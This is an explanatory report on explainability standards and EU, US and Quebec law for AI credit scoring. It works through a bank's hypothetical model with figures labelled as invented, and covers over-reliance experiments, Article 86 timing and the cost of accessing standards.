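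**Security** suffers because explanations reveal how a model works. Suppose a vendor's model multiplies each of 300 features by a weight and adds the results to a constant. A competitor who sees only scores needs 301 well-chosen applications to work out the model. If each score comes with a gradient explanation, which for this kind of model is the list of weights, one application is enough. A neural network is harder to copy, but explanations still give the copier more information per query. Fraudsters can use the same information to find out which figures to fake.

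**Privacy** is at risk even when an explanation names nobody. Shokri, Strobel and Zick showed in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2021) that some explanations help an attacker infer whether a person's record was in the training data. If the bank trained a model only on people who had defaulted, an attacker who learned that someone's record was in the data would also learn that the person had defaulted.

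**Information overload** comes from saying too much. A bank officer given 300 contributions may miss the one that matters, but cutting the list to three may remove it. Overload may also explain why, in the house price experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes.

The problems that explanations cause belong in the risk register alongside the risks that explanations are supposed to reduce. Reducing one of these problems can make another worse. More detail limits guesswork but adds to overload and reveals more to attackers, while a well-written summary reduces overload but may be more persuasive than it should be.

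### What happens when people get explained advice

Over-reliance means following advice when it is wrong. To measure it, researchers have to include wrong advice on purpose and count how often people accept it, with and without explanations. Researchers who report only average accuracy can miss the problem.

Suppose officers accept 80% of correct recommendations and 50% of wrong ones, and explanations raise these rates to 90% and 65%. The table uses these invented figures to show how many of 1,000 decisions would be right, assuming that an officer who rejects a wrong recommendation decides correctly.

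| Share of recommendations that are correct | Right decisions without explanations | Right decisions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 770 | 845 |
| 60% | 680 | 680 |
| 50% | 650 | 625 |

With a good model, explanations seem to work, although officers catch only 35 of the 100 wrong recommendations, compared with 50 without them. The benefit disappears at 60% accuracy, and below that the explanations do harm. If the model is right 90% of the time overall but only half the time for applicants with irregular incomes, explanations help most applicants but harm this group, which most needs an officer's judgment.

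In one medical experiment, explanations did little to protect clinicians from a biased AI model. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) reports that 457 US clinicians used written cases and chest X-rays to diagnose patients who had acute respiratory failure. Some cases came with advice from an ordinary AI model and others from a deliberately biased one that, for example, diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations were heatmaps of the X-rays.

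| Advice | Change in diagnostic accuracy from the 73.0% baseline |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy far more than the ordinary model raised it. Adding explanations to the biased advice recovered about two percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The heatmaps often highlighted parts of the image irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have exposed the fault, yet most of the loss in accuracy remained. Clinicians were judging written cases in an online survey and might do better with real patients. Still, a hospital would have been wrong to count the heatmaps as a control against bias.

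A language model's explanation is usually a few sentences of supporting detail. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) tested the effect of such explanations in a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. The model's responses varied in whether they were correct, included an explanation and cited sources. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the response cited sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

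An inconsistency in a model's reasoning is a useful warning, so a bank that edits that reasoning into clean prose for the loan officer may remove the only visible sign of an error. Sources help differently, by giving people something outside the model to check. The participants answered general questions rather than deciding on someone's loan, so the effect may be a different size at a bank.

Some designs do reduce over-reliance. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several in an experiment where 199 people chose ingredient swaps to make meals healthier, with advice from a simulated AI. Some participants saw the advice and its explanation straight away. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the advice or ask to see it. The designs that forced people to think reduced over-reliance compared with showing the explanation straight away. Participants gave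 the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, which is another reason not to judge a loan officer's screen by a satisfaction survey.

Explanations can also work without such obstacles if they make the AI's answer easy to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve alone but the explanation made the AI's answer easy to verify. When checking the explanation took as much effort as doing the task, people had little reason to check it.

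For the bank, this favours explanations that officers can check against evidence. An officer can check "Missed payment, 12 March, credit bureau record 4471" against a bank statement in a minute, but a chart showing that payment history contributed 0.09 to the risk gives them nothing to check. The bank could also ask officers for their own view before showing them the score, and slip a few applications with known errors into each month's work. It could then use the share of those errors that officers catch to judge how much risk reduction it can claim for its explanations.

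## Does following these standards satisfy European law?

Following these standards does not satisfy European law. TS 6254 and IEEE 2894 can help a bank plan its explanations, but following them creates no presumption of conformity with EU law. CEN and CENELEC have not finished the European standards that should provide that presumption for transparency and human oversight. The Commission has not asked either body to cover the rules that entitle a refused applicant to an explanation. One of those rules, in data protection law, already applies, and in 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU set out what an explanation under that rule must contain.

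### What the AI Act asks for

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including assessing people's creditworthiness. Under Article 13, providers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions for use that describe, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

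Article 13 requires instructions for the deployer. If a vendor supplies the scoring model, the vendor must give these instructions to the bank, but this article doesn't require it to give the applicant anything. A bank that builds its own model is both provider and deployer, so it has to write instructions for its own staff.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The loan officer has to be able to understand the system's limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it. The Act mentions interpretation tools as an example of what to take into account, but doesn't require them. The X-ray experiment with heatmaps suggests that such tools wouldn't be enough on their own.

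Only Article 86 gives the applicant a right. They can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer must have based the decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the applicant must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

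The article refers to the elements of the decision rather than of the model, so if the loan officer turned down an application that the model had scored as acceptable, the bank would have to explain the officer's reasons as well. The Act doesn't specify how detailed the explanation of the "main elements" must be. For the scorecard applicant, the bank might have to give the two deductions, or only say that debts and payment history counted.

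### What the Court of Justice requires of an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15 entitles the person concerned to "meaningful information about the logic involved". On 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the Court of Justice largely settled the scholarly dispute over what that phrase means.

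A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's finances as too weak. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their personal data to reach that result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It might be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

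The table applies the ruling to the bank's possible replies. Only the first row comes directly from the judgment, and the others are an interpretation.

| What the bank sends | Likely to be enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model's formula or parameters | No | The applicant cannot understand them |
| "Your score was below our limit" | No | It leaves out how the bank used the applicant's data |
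| High debts, when the postcode decided the result | No | The bank did not actually apply that reason |
| A list of Shapley values | Doubtful | It divides up the prediction without showing what would have reversed it |
| Both scorecard deductions, and the score without each one | Probably | It shows the data, the rule and what would have changed the result |

The word "actually" requires an explanation to be faithful to how the decision was made, and the TS 6254 definition does not. A bank that relied on that definition could breach the ruling by sending the applicant a justification that played no part in the refusal.

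Trade secrets don't automatically exempt a company from giving an explanation either. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a secret, it has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation case by case. National law can't replace this weighing with a rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is involved. A bank that rents its model therefore has another reason to require the vendor by contract to hand over such information.

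The rule still covers only automated decisions. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21), the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The rule would still cover a bank whose loan officer signs off nearly every refusal the model recommends. If officers overturn a third of the recommendations after reading the file, the bank can better argue that people make the decisions. Article 86 is meant to help in such cases because it covers decisions that people make with the help of a high-risk system. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

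Under Directive (EU) 2023/2225, consumers applying for credit have a right to a clear and comprehensible explanation when a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess their creditworthiness, and to a review of the decision. The directive requires member states to apply these rules from 20 November 2026. For an ordinary personal loan, Article 86 of the AI Act may add little to these rights and those under the GDPR.

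### Why the two guides give no presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard gives no presumption of conformity until the European Commission cites it in the Official Journal, as the Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026. The Commission requests these standards from three recognised European organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. IEEE is not one of them, and TS 6254 is an international document that the Commission did not request. Adoption by CEN alone would not be enough. EN ISO/IEC 12792 is a European standard, but a bank that uses its headings gets no presumption that it complies with Article 13.

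The Commission could ask CEN to adapt TS 6254, but the adapted version would need to be quite different. The checklist for assessing standards calls for clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and for reproducible tests that can show compliance objectively, whereas TS 6254 mostly gives guidance on choosing a method.

Auditable requirements don't guarantee that a standard will be accepted either. The Commission found ISO/IEC 42001, the certifiable management system standard, unsuitable for covering the quality management duties in Article 17, because the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in what they mean by risk and in what their management systems are for. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 may still help a bank organise its work, but it can't replace the European standard.

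Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a provider can comply without one. For credit scoring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body. It could use TS 6254 to record who needs an explanation, what each person needs to know and why it chose a particular method. An authority could accept this record as evidence, but the provider would have to show that its choices met Article 13. A provider using a harmonised standard could instead start by showing that it had followed the standard.

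Under the Act, the Commission can write its own common specifications when suitable standards are missing. In February the Commission had no plans to write any, but it said it might issue guidance to fill gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, such as the language model a bank might use to read payslips. The Commission instead points model providers to a voluntary code of practice, but following the code gives no presumption of conformity.

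### The prEN 18229 series and EN 18286

The European standards closest to explanation are in the prEN 18229 series on trustworthy AI. In February 2026, a single part was supposed to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a status list from Luxembourg's public quality portal, listed three parts.

| Document | Subject | Related article of the AI Act | Latest known stage |
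|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Draft of May 2026, sent to enquiry |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | Under development |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | Under development |
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Published in July 2026, cited in the Official Journal in October |

Portail Qualité uses "under development" broadly, including for the logging part, which had already gone to enquiry. In late October, the European Parliament's briefing still described every requested standard except EN 18286 as under development.

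Because of the split, each part can progress separately, and the logging standard could be cited in the Official Journal first. A provider that followed it would then have a presumption of conformity for its record-keeping, but not for whether a loan officer can interpret the score.

The free abstract of the transparency part doesn't mention explanation. It lists "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance for transparency of AI systems", mainly for organisations that place systems on the market or put them into service. CEN describes the scope of the logging part in the same words, with "logging" in place of "transparency". The full text of the transparency part may well set requirements for explanations, since Article 13 requires output that deployers can interpret. But a bank can't safely assume that it will, or that a clause written for deployers would help to explain a refusal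 to an applicant.

More is public about the logging draft, whose contents list covers events that support the analysis of hazardous situations, signal a possible substantial modification, or help the provider and deployer monitor the system. These records could help someone reconstruct a refusal, but no heading in the draft covers the reasons for an individual decision. The draft's requirements also include parts of other documents, among them EN 18286, the risk management draft prEN 18228 and ISO/IEC's logging standard, so a provider that wants to follow the draft will need those documents too.

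EN 18286 is the only standard to have finished the process so far. Portail Qualité listed it as published in July, and the Commission cited it in October, which the European Parliament's briefing gives as the publication date. The standard supports Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system with written policies, procedures and responsibilities. A bank that builds its own model could use this system to make sure someone tests the explanations before launch.

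### When the duties start

CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025. The Commission had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, their scope and structure, and how they fitted together. The delay contributed to the amendment of the AI Act in July 2026. A recital of the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, cites late standards as one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected.

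The amendment moved the main duties for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14, to two new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone systems in Annex III, such as credit scoring. This is 16 months later than planned.
- **2 August 2028** for systems in regulated products, such as medical devices. This is a delay of 12 months.

Both dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the transparency standard is late again. Until they start, EN 18286's presumption of conformity has little practical use, because the Article 17 duties are also postponed. But providers can already build their quality management systems around the standard's finished text.

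### Does Article 86 have any effect yet?

Formally, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the Act's general starting date applies to it. *Article 113*, a consolidated version of the amended provision, still gives that date as 2 August 2026. An applicant who found *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu would see the same date and might expect the bank to explain its decision.

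In practice, the applicant probably could not enforce the right. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies the uses in Annex III as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. The applicant could reply that Annex III already names credit scoring, so it is obvious which systems Article 86 covers. This argument is reasonable because the legislators could have postponed Article 86 explicitly but did not.

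Article 111 is harder to get around. It covers high-risk systems that are already on the market or in service before the postponed rules start. The Act applies to their operators, including deployers, only if the systems undergo significant design changes from that date onwards. Any system that refuses a loan before 2 December 2027 must already be in service before that date, so the bank is exempt when it makes the decision. The article refers to "the date of application of Chapter III", although the sections of that chapter start on different dates. The natural reading is the date for the high-risk rules, and the law firm Cooley also ties the exemption to the compliance date for those rules.

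Article 86 therefore has no practical effect before 2 December 2027, unless a court reads these provisions differently. An applicant who wants reasons today should rely on the GDPR and consumer credit law instead.

The exemption may also outlast that date. If the bank put its model into service in March 2026 and never significantly changes its design, an applicant refused in 2029 would still have no right under Article 86. According to Cooley, the exemption applies by type and model, so a vendor can keep supplying copies of an old system as long as the design stays materially the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design does not change.

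Retraining could end the exemption, but it is unclear in which cases. The Act's recitals equate a significant change with a "substantial modification", broadly a change that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose, but an old scoring model never had such an assessment. Updating the same scorecard with last year's loans may not count, whereas replacing it with a neural network probably would. The Act directs the Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification.

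### Who writes the standards, and who can watch

The technical committee that drafts these standards, JTC 21, works largely in private, although its texts can gain legal effect. In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the work, and it wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and make minutes and working documents public.

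The Commission answered that drafts, agendas and minutes are not part of EU law, so the public has no overriding interest in seeing them. Following a 2024 judgment of the Court of Justice, it accepted a duty to disclose standards once it has cited them, but said that disclosing preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also said that it did not hold the experts' affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and its code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation.

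In response to the complaint that industry dominates the committee, the Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. It added that industry had a central role because the work is highly technical and companies are the standards' main users. The headcount doesn't settle the complaint, because an expert whose employer pays for full-time attendance can shape a text more than several who come to occasional meetings. The Commission acknowledges that civil society groups struggle with the length and cost of the process, even though it funds some of them. The European Trade Union Confederation, for example, receives an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, including AI.

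The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied on transparency at first. In her April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the Court had ruled on finished standards but had not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants.

The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission meaningfully reviews standards before approving them, but suggested ways for it to encourage more openness in the standards bodies. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), a news item published two days later, described these suggestions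 as a request. The Commission made its arguments about drafts and minutes in February, so they are not a reply to that request.

Publishing minutes earlier would give consumer groups a better chance to object in time. Experts decide during drafting, for example, whether the transparency standard will require an explanation of each score or only a general description of the model. The Commission is right that an unfinished draft binds nobody, and it points out that anyone can comment during the public enquiry. But under the accelerated procedure, a consumer group that spotted a weak clause on explanations at that stage might have to wait years for the next version to correct it.

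The rules on European standardisation may change. Adach (2026), writing for the industry group OpenForum Europe in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, reports that the Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the one from 2012.

### Explanations in the United States and Quebec

American lenders had to give reasons for refusals long before machine learning became common. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules (Regulation B), a lender must either give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them that they can request those reasons. This applies whether a person or a model made the decision. Telling the applicant that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not specific enough.

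The official commentary on Regulation B is more precise than Article 86. A lender's reasons must relate to factors it actually considered or scored, and it can't leave out a principal reason. A letter to the scorecard applicant that mentioned only the debts would break this rule. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. However, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Excessive obligations in relation to income" could be enough, even though it wouldn't tell the applicant how far the debts had to fall. The Court of Justice suggested describing what would have changed the result, which is more useful to someone who plans to apply again.

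Quebec's private-sector privacy law is closer to the GDPR because it covers decisions based exclusively on automated processing. The organisation has to tell people that it made the decision this way. If they ask, it also has to tell them the reasons and the principal factors and parameters behind the decision, what personal information it used, and that they have the right to correct that information. They can put their case to an employee who can review the decision. An applicant whose record wrongly shows a missed payment could find the error in the bank's reply and have it corrected.

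## What happens when one credit-scoring system is taken through all of them?

A bank that works through the standards in order gets a sensible list of tasks and headings for most of its paperwork. It still has to choose nearly every number that matters to a refused applicant, including how many false explanations it will tolerate.

Suppose the bank receives 10,000 loan applications a year and refuses 2,000. Its engineers have built a neural network that predicts the risk of default, and the bank refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 0.50. The bank chose the network because it makes the right decision one percentage point more often, or 100 more times a year, than a scorecard the engineers built for comparison. These figures and all the bank's results below are invented.

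### Eight steps, from stakeholders to logs

The bank starts by listing who needs an explanation, choosing five of the ten kinds of stakeholder in TS 6254: the applicant, the loan officer, the auditor, the regulator and the credit bureau. It classifies the applicant as an AI subject. The IEEE guide's description of AI subjects, quoted by Elia and colleagues as "organizations or entities who are impacted", fits an individual applicant less well. Neither document ranks the five stakeholders. The bank decides to put the applicant's need for a true reason above the loan officer's need for a quick one, and makes a compliance manager responsible for enforcing this.

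Next the bank chooses an explanation method and a reference group to compare applicants with. TS 6254 covers feature-based explanations such as Shapley values, but its freely available parts don't specify which group to use. One refused applicant has a predicted risk of 0.60. Income contributes 0.35 and debts 0.15 when the applicant is compared with approved borrowers, but debts contribute more than income when the comparison is with all past applicants. The bank chooses approved borrowers because refused applicants usually want to know why other people got a loan. Since the order of the reasons depends on this choice, the bank's letters will list the reasons without ranking them.

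The bank then records its choice of reference group in the life cycle. Under ISO/IEC 5338, the choice fits best in design and development, next to the choice of algorithm. The requirement it serves ("every reason in a refusal letter must have raised the predicted risk") belongs in the earlier inception stage, because otherwise the team could write the requirement to suit the tool. The engineers save the sample of approved borrowers as a fixed file and decide to replace it at every retraining and at least once a year. They had to set the yearly limit themselves.

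The bank uses ISO/IEC 12792 for the transparency items. It lists personal loans under intended purposes, and poor results for applicants with irregular incomes under functional limitations. The standard has no heading for a reference group, so the bank describes the group under the processing algorithm, where an auditor would probably look. It publishes the limitation but keeps the sample confidential because it consists of customers' records.

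The risk register needs two entries. The ISO/IEC 23894 entry covers complaints and fines, which are risks to the bank. The entry for the European draft prEN 18228 covers harm to applicants:

- **Hazard:** the explanation tool names a feature that hardly affected the score.
- **Hazardous situation:** an applicant receives the letter and relies on it.
- **Harm:** the applicant loses the chance to contest the real reason, or spends a year fixing the wrong problem.

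The free sample of prEN 18228 from iTeh Standards lists separate clauses on acceptability criteria for individual remaining risks and for the overall remaining risk. It also places the written test plan in the risk management file. The bank therefore writes down its test and limit before it has any results.

According to Elia and colleagues, the measures in the IEEE guide include fidelity (another word for faithfulness) and sensitivity, which is how much an explanation changes after a small disturbance. The bank tests its letters with a short version of the deletion test. For each reason in a letter, it replaces that feature with approved borrowers' values and scores the application again. If the average risk falls by less than 0.01, the letter fails. The letter to the applicant scored at 0.60 passes because replacing either feature cuts the risk by at least 0.20. Of the 500 letters tested,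 20 (4%) fail.

The bank then gives the applicant a reason, as EU law requires. The Court of Justice has suggested describing what would have changed the result, so the bank reruns the model and writes that income and debts both counted, and that either €400 more in monthly income or €250 less in monthly debt payments would have led to approval. It rounds both figures up so that either change would be enough. It also says that the figures applied on the day of the decision, because it may retrain the model before the applicant tries again.

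The last step is to keep the logs. CEN-CENELEC's *AI system logging* (2025), the European version of the draft ISO/IEC 24970, defines common logging capabilities and a model for organising the information. CEN's own logging draft, prEN 18229-1, has headings for retention, privacy and continual reassessment of which events to log. For as long as an applicant can complain, the bank keeps the applicant's data, the model version, the reference sample's file number, the letter and its test result.

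| Step | Main documents | What they supply | What the bank decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the stakeholders | TS 6254, IEEE 2894 | Roles and typical aims | Whose need comes first |
| Choose a method and reference group | TS 6254, IEEE 2894 | Families of methods | The method, the group and the output to explain |
| Record the choice | ISO/IEC 5338, TS 6254 | Life cycle stages | Who signs, and when the choice expires |
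| Fill in the transparency items | ISO/IEC 12792 | Names and definitions of items | Which items to disclose, and to whom |
| Write the risk entry | ISO/IEC 23894, prEN 18228 | A process and a duty to set criteria | The acceptable level of risk |
| Test the explanations | TS 6254, IEEE 2894, NIST's four principles | Properties to test | The test, the cut-off and the pass mark |
| Give the applicant a reason | TS 6254, EU law | Forms of explanation and a legal minimum | The wording and how many alternatives to offer |
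| Keep the logs | ISO/IEC 24970, prEN 18229-1 (both drafts) | Types of event and logging requirements | Whether to store each explanation, and for how long beyond any legal minimum |

### Are 80 false reasons a year too many?

If 4% of all refusal letters fail, 80 people a year read a reason that was not a main cause of the result. The bank tested only 500 letters, so the true figure could be between about 50 and 120. The figure also depends on the cut-off. If the bank required each reason to change the risk by at least 0.05, then 45 of the 500 letters might fail, which would mean 180 people a year.

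None of the freely available texts gives a limit to compare this with. The draft prEN 18228 lets the provider decide what level of risk is acceptable, the NIST paper sets no target, and ETSI's accuracy requirement covers only decisions.

Elia and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for LIME and SHAP, in which a combined score above 0.8 is good and above 0.9 is "pretty good". Engineers first check that the explanations change when they scramble the training labels or the model's parameters, which gives a fidelity score of 0 or 1. They then measure how similar the explanations stay across slightly different sets of data, on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiply the two scores. The bank's tool could pass the first check, get 0.92 on the second and be rated "pretty good" while 80 people a year still received false reasons. The score measures whether a method suits a model, so it can't replace a count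 of the letters that give false reasons.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* describes how to turn a failure rate into a grade. Its worked example uses published test results for GPT-4-0314, an old language model that revealed private email addresses in 0%, 51% and 84% of trials as the prompts became more forceful. Eticas converts these rates into severities of 1, 4 and 5, and the worst one determines the grade, an E. The top severity starts at 60% for data a user entered, but at 30% for data the model memorised in training, because people have no way of knowing about that exposure. By the same reasoning, the bank should be strict about false letters, since applicants can seldom spot them. But it can't look up a threshold for them, because Eticas keeps most of its thresholds private.

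The bank could start by checking who receives the 80 letters. Suppose 40 go to the 200 refused applicants with irregular incomes. The failure rate is then 20% in that group and about 2% among everyone else. An overall limit of 5% would not reveal this difference, so the bank also needs a limit for each group.

The bank should then compare ways to avoid the failures. Switching to the scorecard would eliminate false reasons, but the bank would make 100 fewer right decisions a year. It could instead keep its current model and test every letter before sending it. With two reasons and 100 approved borrowers to compare against, each letter needs 200 runs of the model, which take one second at 5 milliseconds a run. Staff could then find the real reasons for the 80 failed letters by hand, which would take 40 hours a year at half an hour a letter. Once the bank knows how little work this takes, it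 can hardly defend sending the failed letters.

Some false letters will still pass the test. To estimate how many, the engineers could train practice models whose reasons they know, write false letters about them and measure what share the test catches. If it catches 90% and raises no false alarms, the 80 failures mean there are about 89 false letters a year, and about 9 of them reach applicants.

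The bank might therefore have decided in advance to allow no more than 10 undetected false letters a year, and no more than 1% of refusals in any group. Nine letters is within the overall limit. But if half of them go to people with irregular incomes, the rate in that group is about 2%, so the bank has to stop using the network for those applications and use the scorecard or an officer's judgment instead.

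An authority might still object that even one false reason is too many. The law requires the bank to give the reason it actually applied, so the limit can't make the nine letters lawful. The limit is a rule for when the bank should stop using the tool. To defend this rule, the bank can show the practice-model results, the cost of manual checks and the comparison with the scorecard. These fit the draft's definition of objective evidence, "data supporting the existence or verity of something". The draft also has an annex on such evidence for acceptability criteria.

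### One fact in several files

The model's weakness with irregular incomes now appears in the transparency items, the risk register, the test report, the technical documentation, the instructions for loan officers and the training slides. If the bank retrains the model four times a year, staff have to check or update each of these six files four times, or 24 times in total. If they get each one right 95% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake during the year is 71%. An officer might then rely on instructions for a model that the bank has replaced.

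It is safer to keep one master entry for each fact, with a number, an owner and a date, and have the other files refer to it. But the bank can't merge entries just because they use the same word. It has filed refused applicants under "AI subjects", while in prEN 18228 a "subject" is someone who takes part in testing under real-world conditions. A file on "subjects" could cover either refused applicants or the volunteers who tried out the letters, and the bank has different obligations to each group.

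### When the supplier keeps the model closed

If the bank instead rents the model from a supplier that returns only a score, it can still run its deletion test by replacing a feature and requesting a new score, but it pays for each one. If SHAP needs 1,000 scores per explanation and the supplier charges one cent per score, explaining 2,000 refusals a year costs €20,000. The supplier may also limit the number of queries to prevent copying of the model.

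Hidden inputs are harder to deal with. If the supplier adds credit bureau data that the bank never sees, the bank can't replace those features in the test. An applicant refused because of the hidden data would get a letter about income and debts, and the test would show only that neither mattered much.

The supplier might also change the model without telling anyone. The bank can detect many such changes by submitting the same 50 invented applications every night. If the scores change, the bank should stop using old test results.

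Under prEN 18228, the provider sets the criteria for acceptable risk. If the bank rents the model, the provider would normally be the supplier, which could then decide that 80 false reasons are acceptable even though the bank signs the letters. The bank's contract should give it the supplier's criteria and test results, notice of every model change, a list of all inputs and enough queries to run its own tests. If the supplier refuses all of this, the bank has a good reason to go back to its scorecard.

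### Drafts that cite old titles

The bank's compliance manager may look in prEN 18228 for related requirements and find a reference to prEN 18229-1, "Logging, transparency and human oversight". But the May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1 covers only logging and has no rules on transparency.

The three subjects have moved between parts more than once. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229*, a catalogue entry from the Serbian standards institute, shows that Part 1 was originally meant to cover all three. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3* (2026) records a new project, approved in March, to cover both transparency and human oversight. Part 3 has since been narrowed to human oversight, and DIN sells CEN's draft under that title in an edition dated September 2026.

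The old title matters because prEN 18228 lists the document as a normative reference, which makes some or all of its content part of the requirements. The logging draft cites prEN 18228 in the same way, so a change in either could affect the other. The page headers of CEN's logging draft also carry the wrong number, 18226-1. The editors will probably correct such errors before publication. Until then, the bank should record the number, title and date of every draft it uses, and check all three again before the high-risk duties start in December 2027.

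### What it costs to read the rules

Three of the main texts, all from ISO/IEC, cost 540 Swiss francs in total. *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (TS 6254, 2025) costs 204 francs, *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) costs 181, and *Guidance on risk management* (2023) costs 155. A reseller charges 83 dollars before tax for IEEE's 55-page guide.

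DIN charges even for drafts, from €90.50 for CEN's logging draft and from €105.20 for the one on human oversight, and a buyer will need the final versions too. The same text can also be cheaper in another edition. DIN sells the ISO/IEC edition of the transparency taxonomy from €207.20 and the German version, DIN's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2026), from €155.30.

A bank can easily afford these sums, but they are a bigger obstacle for a refused applicant who wants to check whether the bank followed the standards it cites, or for a small consumer group that would need to buy all the standards.

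A 2024 ruling by the Court of Justice helps with access to some of the texts. In case C-588/21 P, the European Commission had refused a request from Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know for four harmonised standards. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024), the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure and annulled the refusal, but did not question the copyright. Kanevskaia, in *Is it really all about the money*, describes the ruling more broadly, as requiring free access because these standards form part of EU law. National standards bodies then set up access platforms, according to *New ruling in the case of 'Free access to harmonised standards'*, an article by IBF Solutions, which sells product safety software.

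For the bank's applicant, the ruling covers EN 18286, the quality management standard, which the Commission has cited in the Official Journal. It should also cover the risk management and logging standards if the Commission cites them. It does not cover TS 6254 or the IEEE guide, the two documents most directly about explanations, because neither is a harmonised standard.

International standards that EU rules rely on are a harder case. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) covers an April ruling on a directive that uses ISO methods to measure tar and nicotine. The Court held that people must have free access to those methods and that the EU must bear the cost. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC welcome Court of Justice judgment confirming the current approach* (2026) again stresses that copyright protection remains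 untouched.

The AI Act differs from that directive because the link to an international standard can be indirect. The logging draft, for example, takes some of its requirements from ISO/IEC 24970, so an applicant with free access to the draft would still need the ISO/IEC standard. ISO and IEC have resisted a broad reading of the 2024 ruling. *Case T-631/24* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) summarises their action against the Commission, which they argue failed to assess whether there was an overriding public interest in disclosing international standards, as opposed to harmonised ones.

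### Has anyone tried the proposed templates?

Researchers have proposed several ways to fill these gaps but have done little to test them in practice. The MQG4AI template by Elia and colleagues addresses duplicate records. It gives each design decision an entry that lists the information the decision depends on, the later stages it affects, the method, the readers, any open questions and the related risks. The bank could create an entry for its reference group and link it to the test, the risk register and the monitoring plan. After retraining, staff would follow the links to see what needs checking.

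The template is free on GitHub, and Elia and colleagues have worked through one entry, for the combined score described above. That score comes from earlier research, which tested it with three types of model on two datasets. Elia and colleagues leave two tasks to future work: trying the whole template on a real project and building software to update the links automatically. For now, staff would have to update the links by hand, so the links could become outdated just as the files do. The worked entry lists its readers as data scientists, domain experts, regulators and AI users, so the bank would have to add the applicant.

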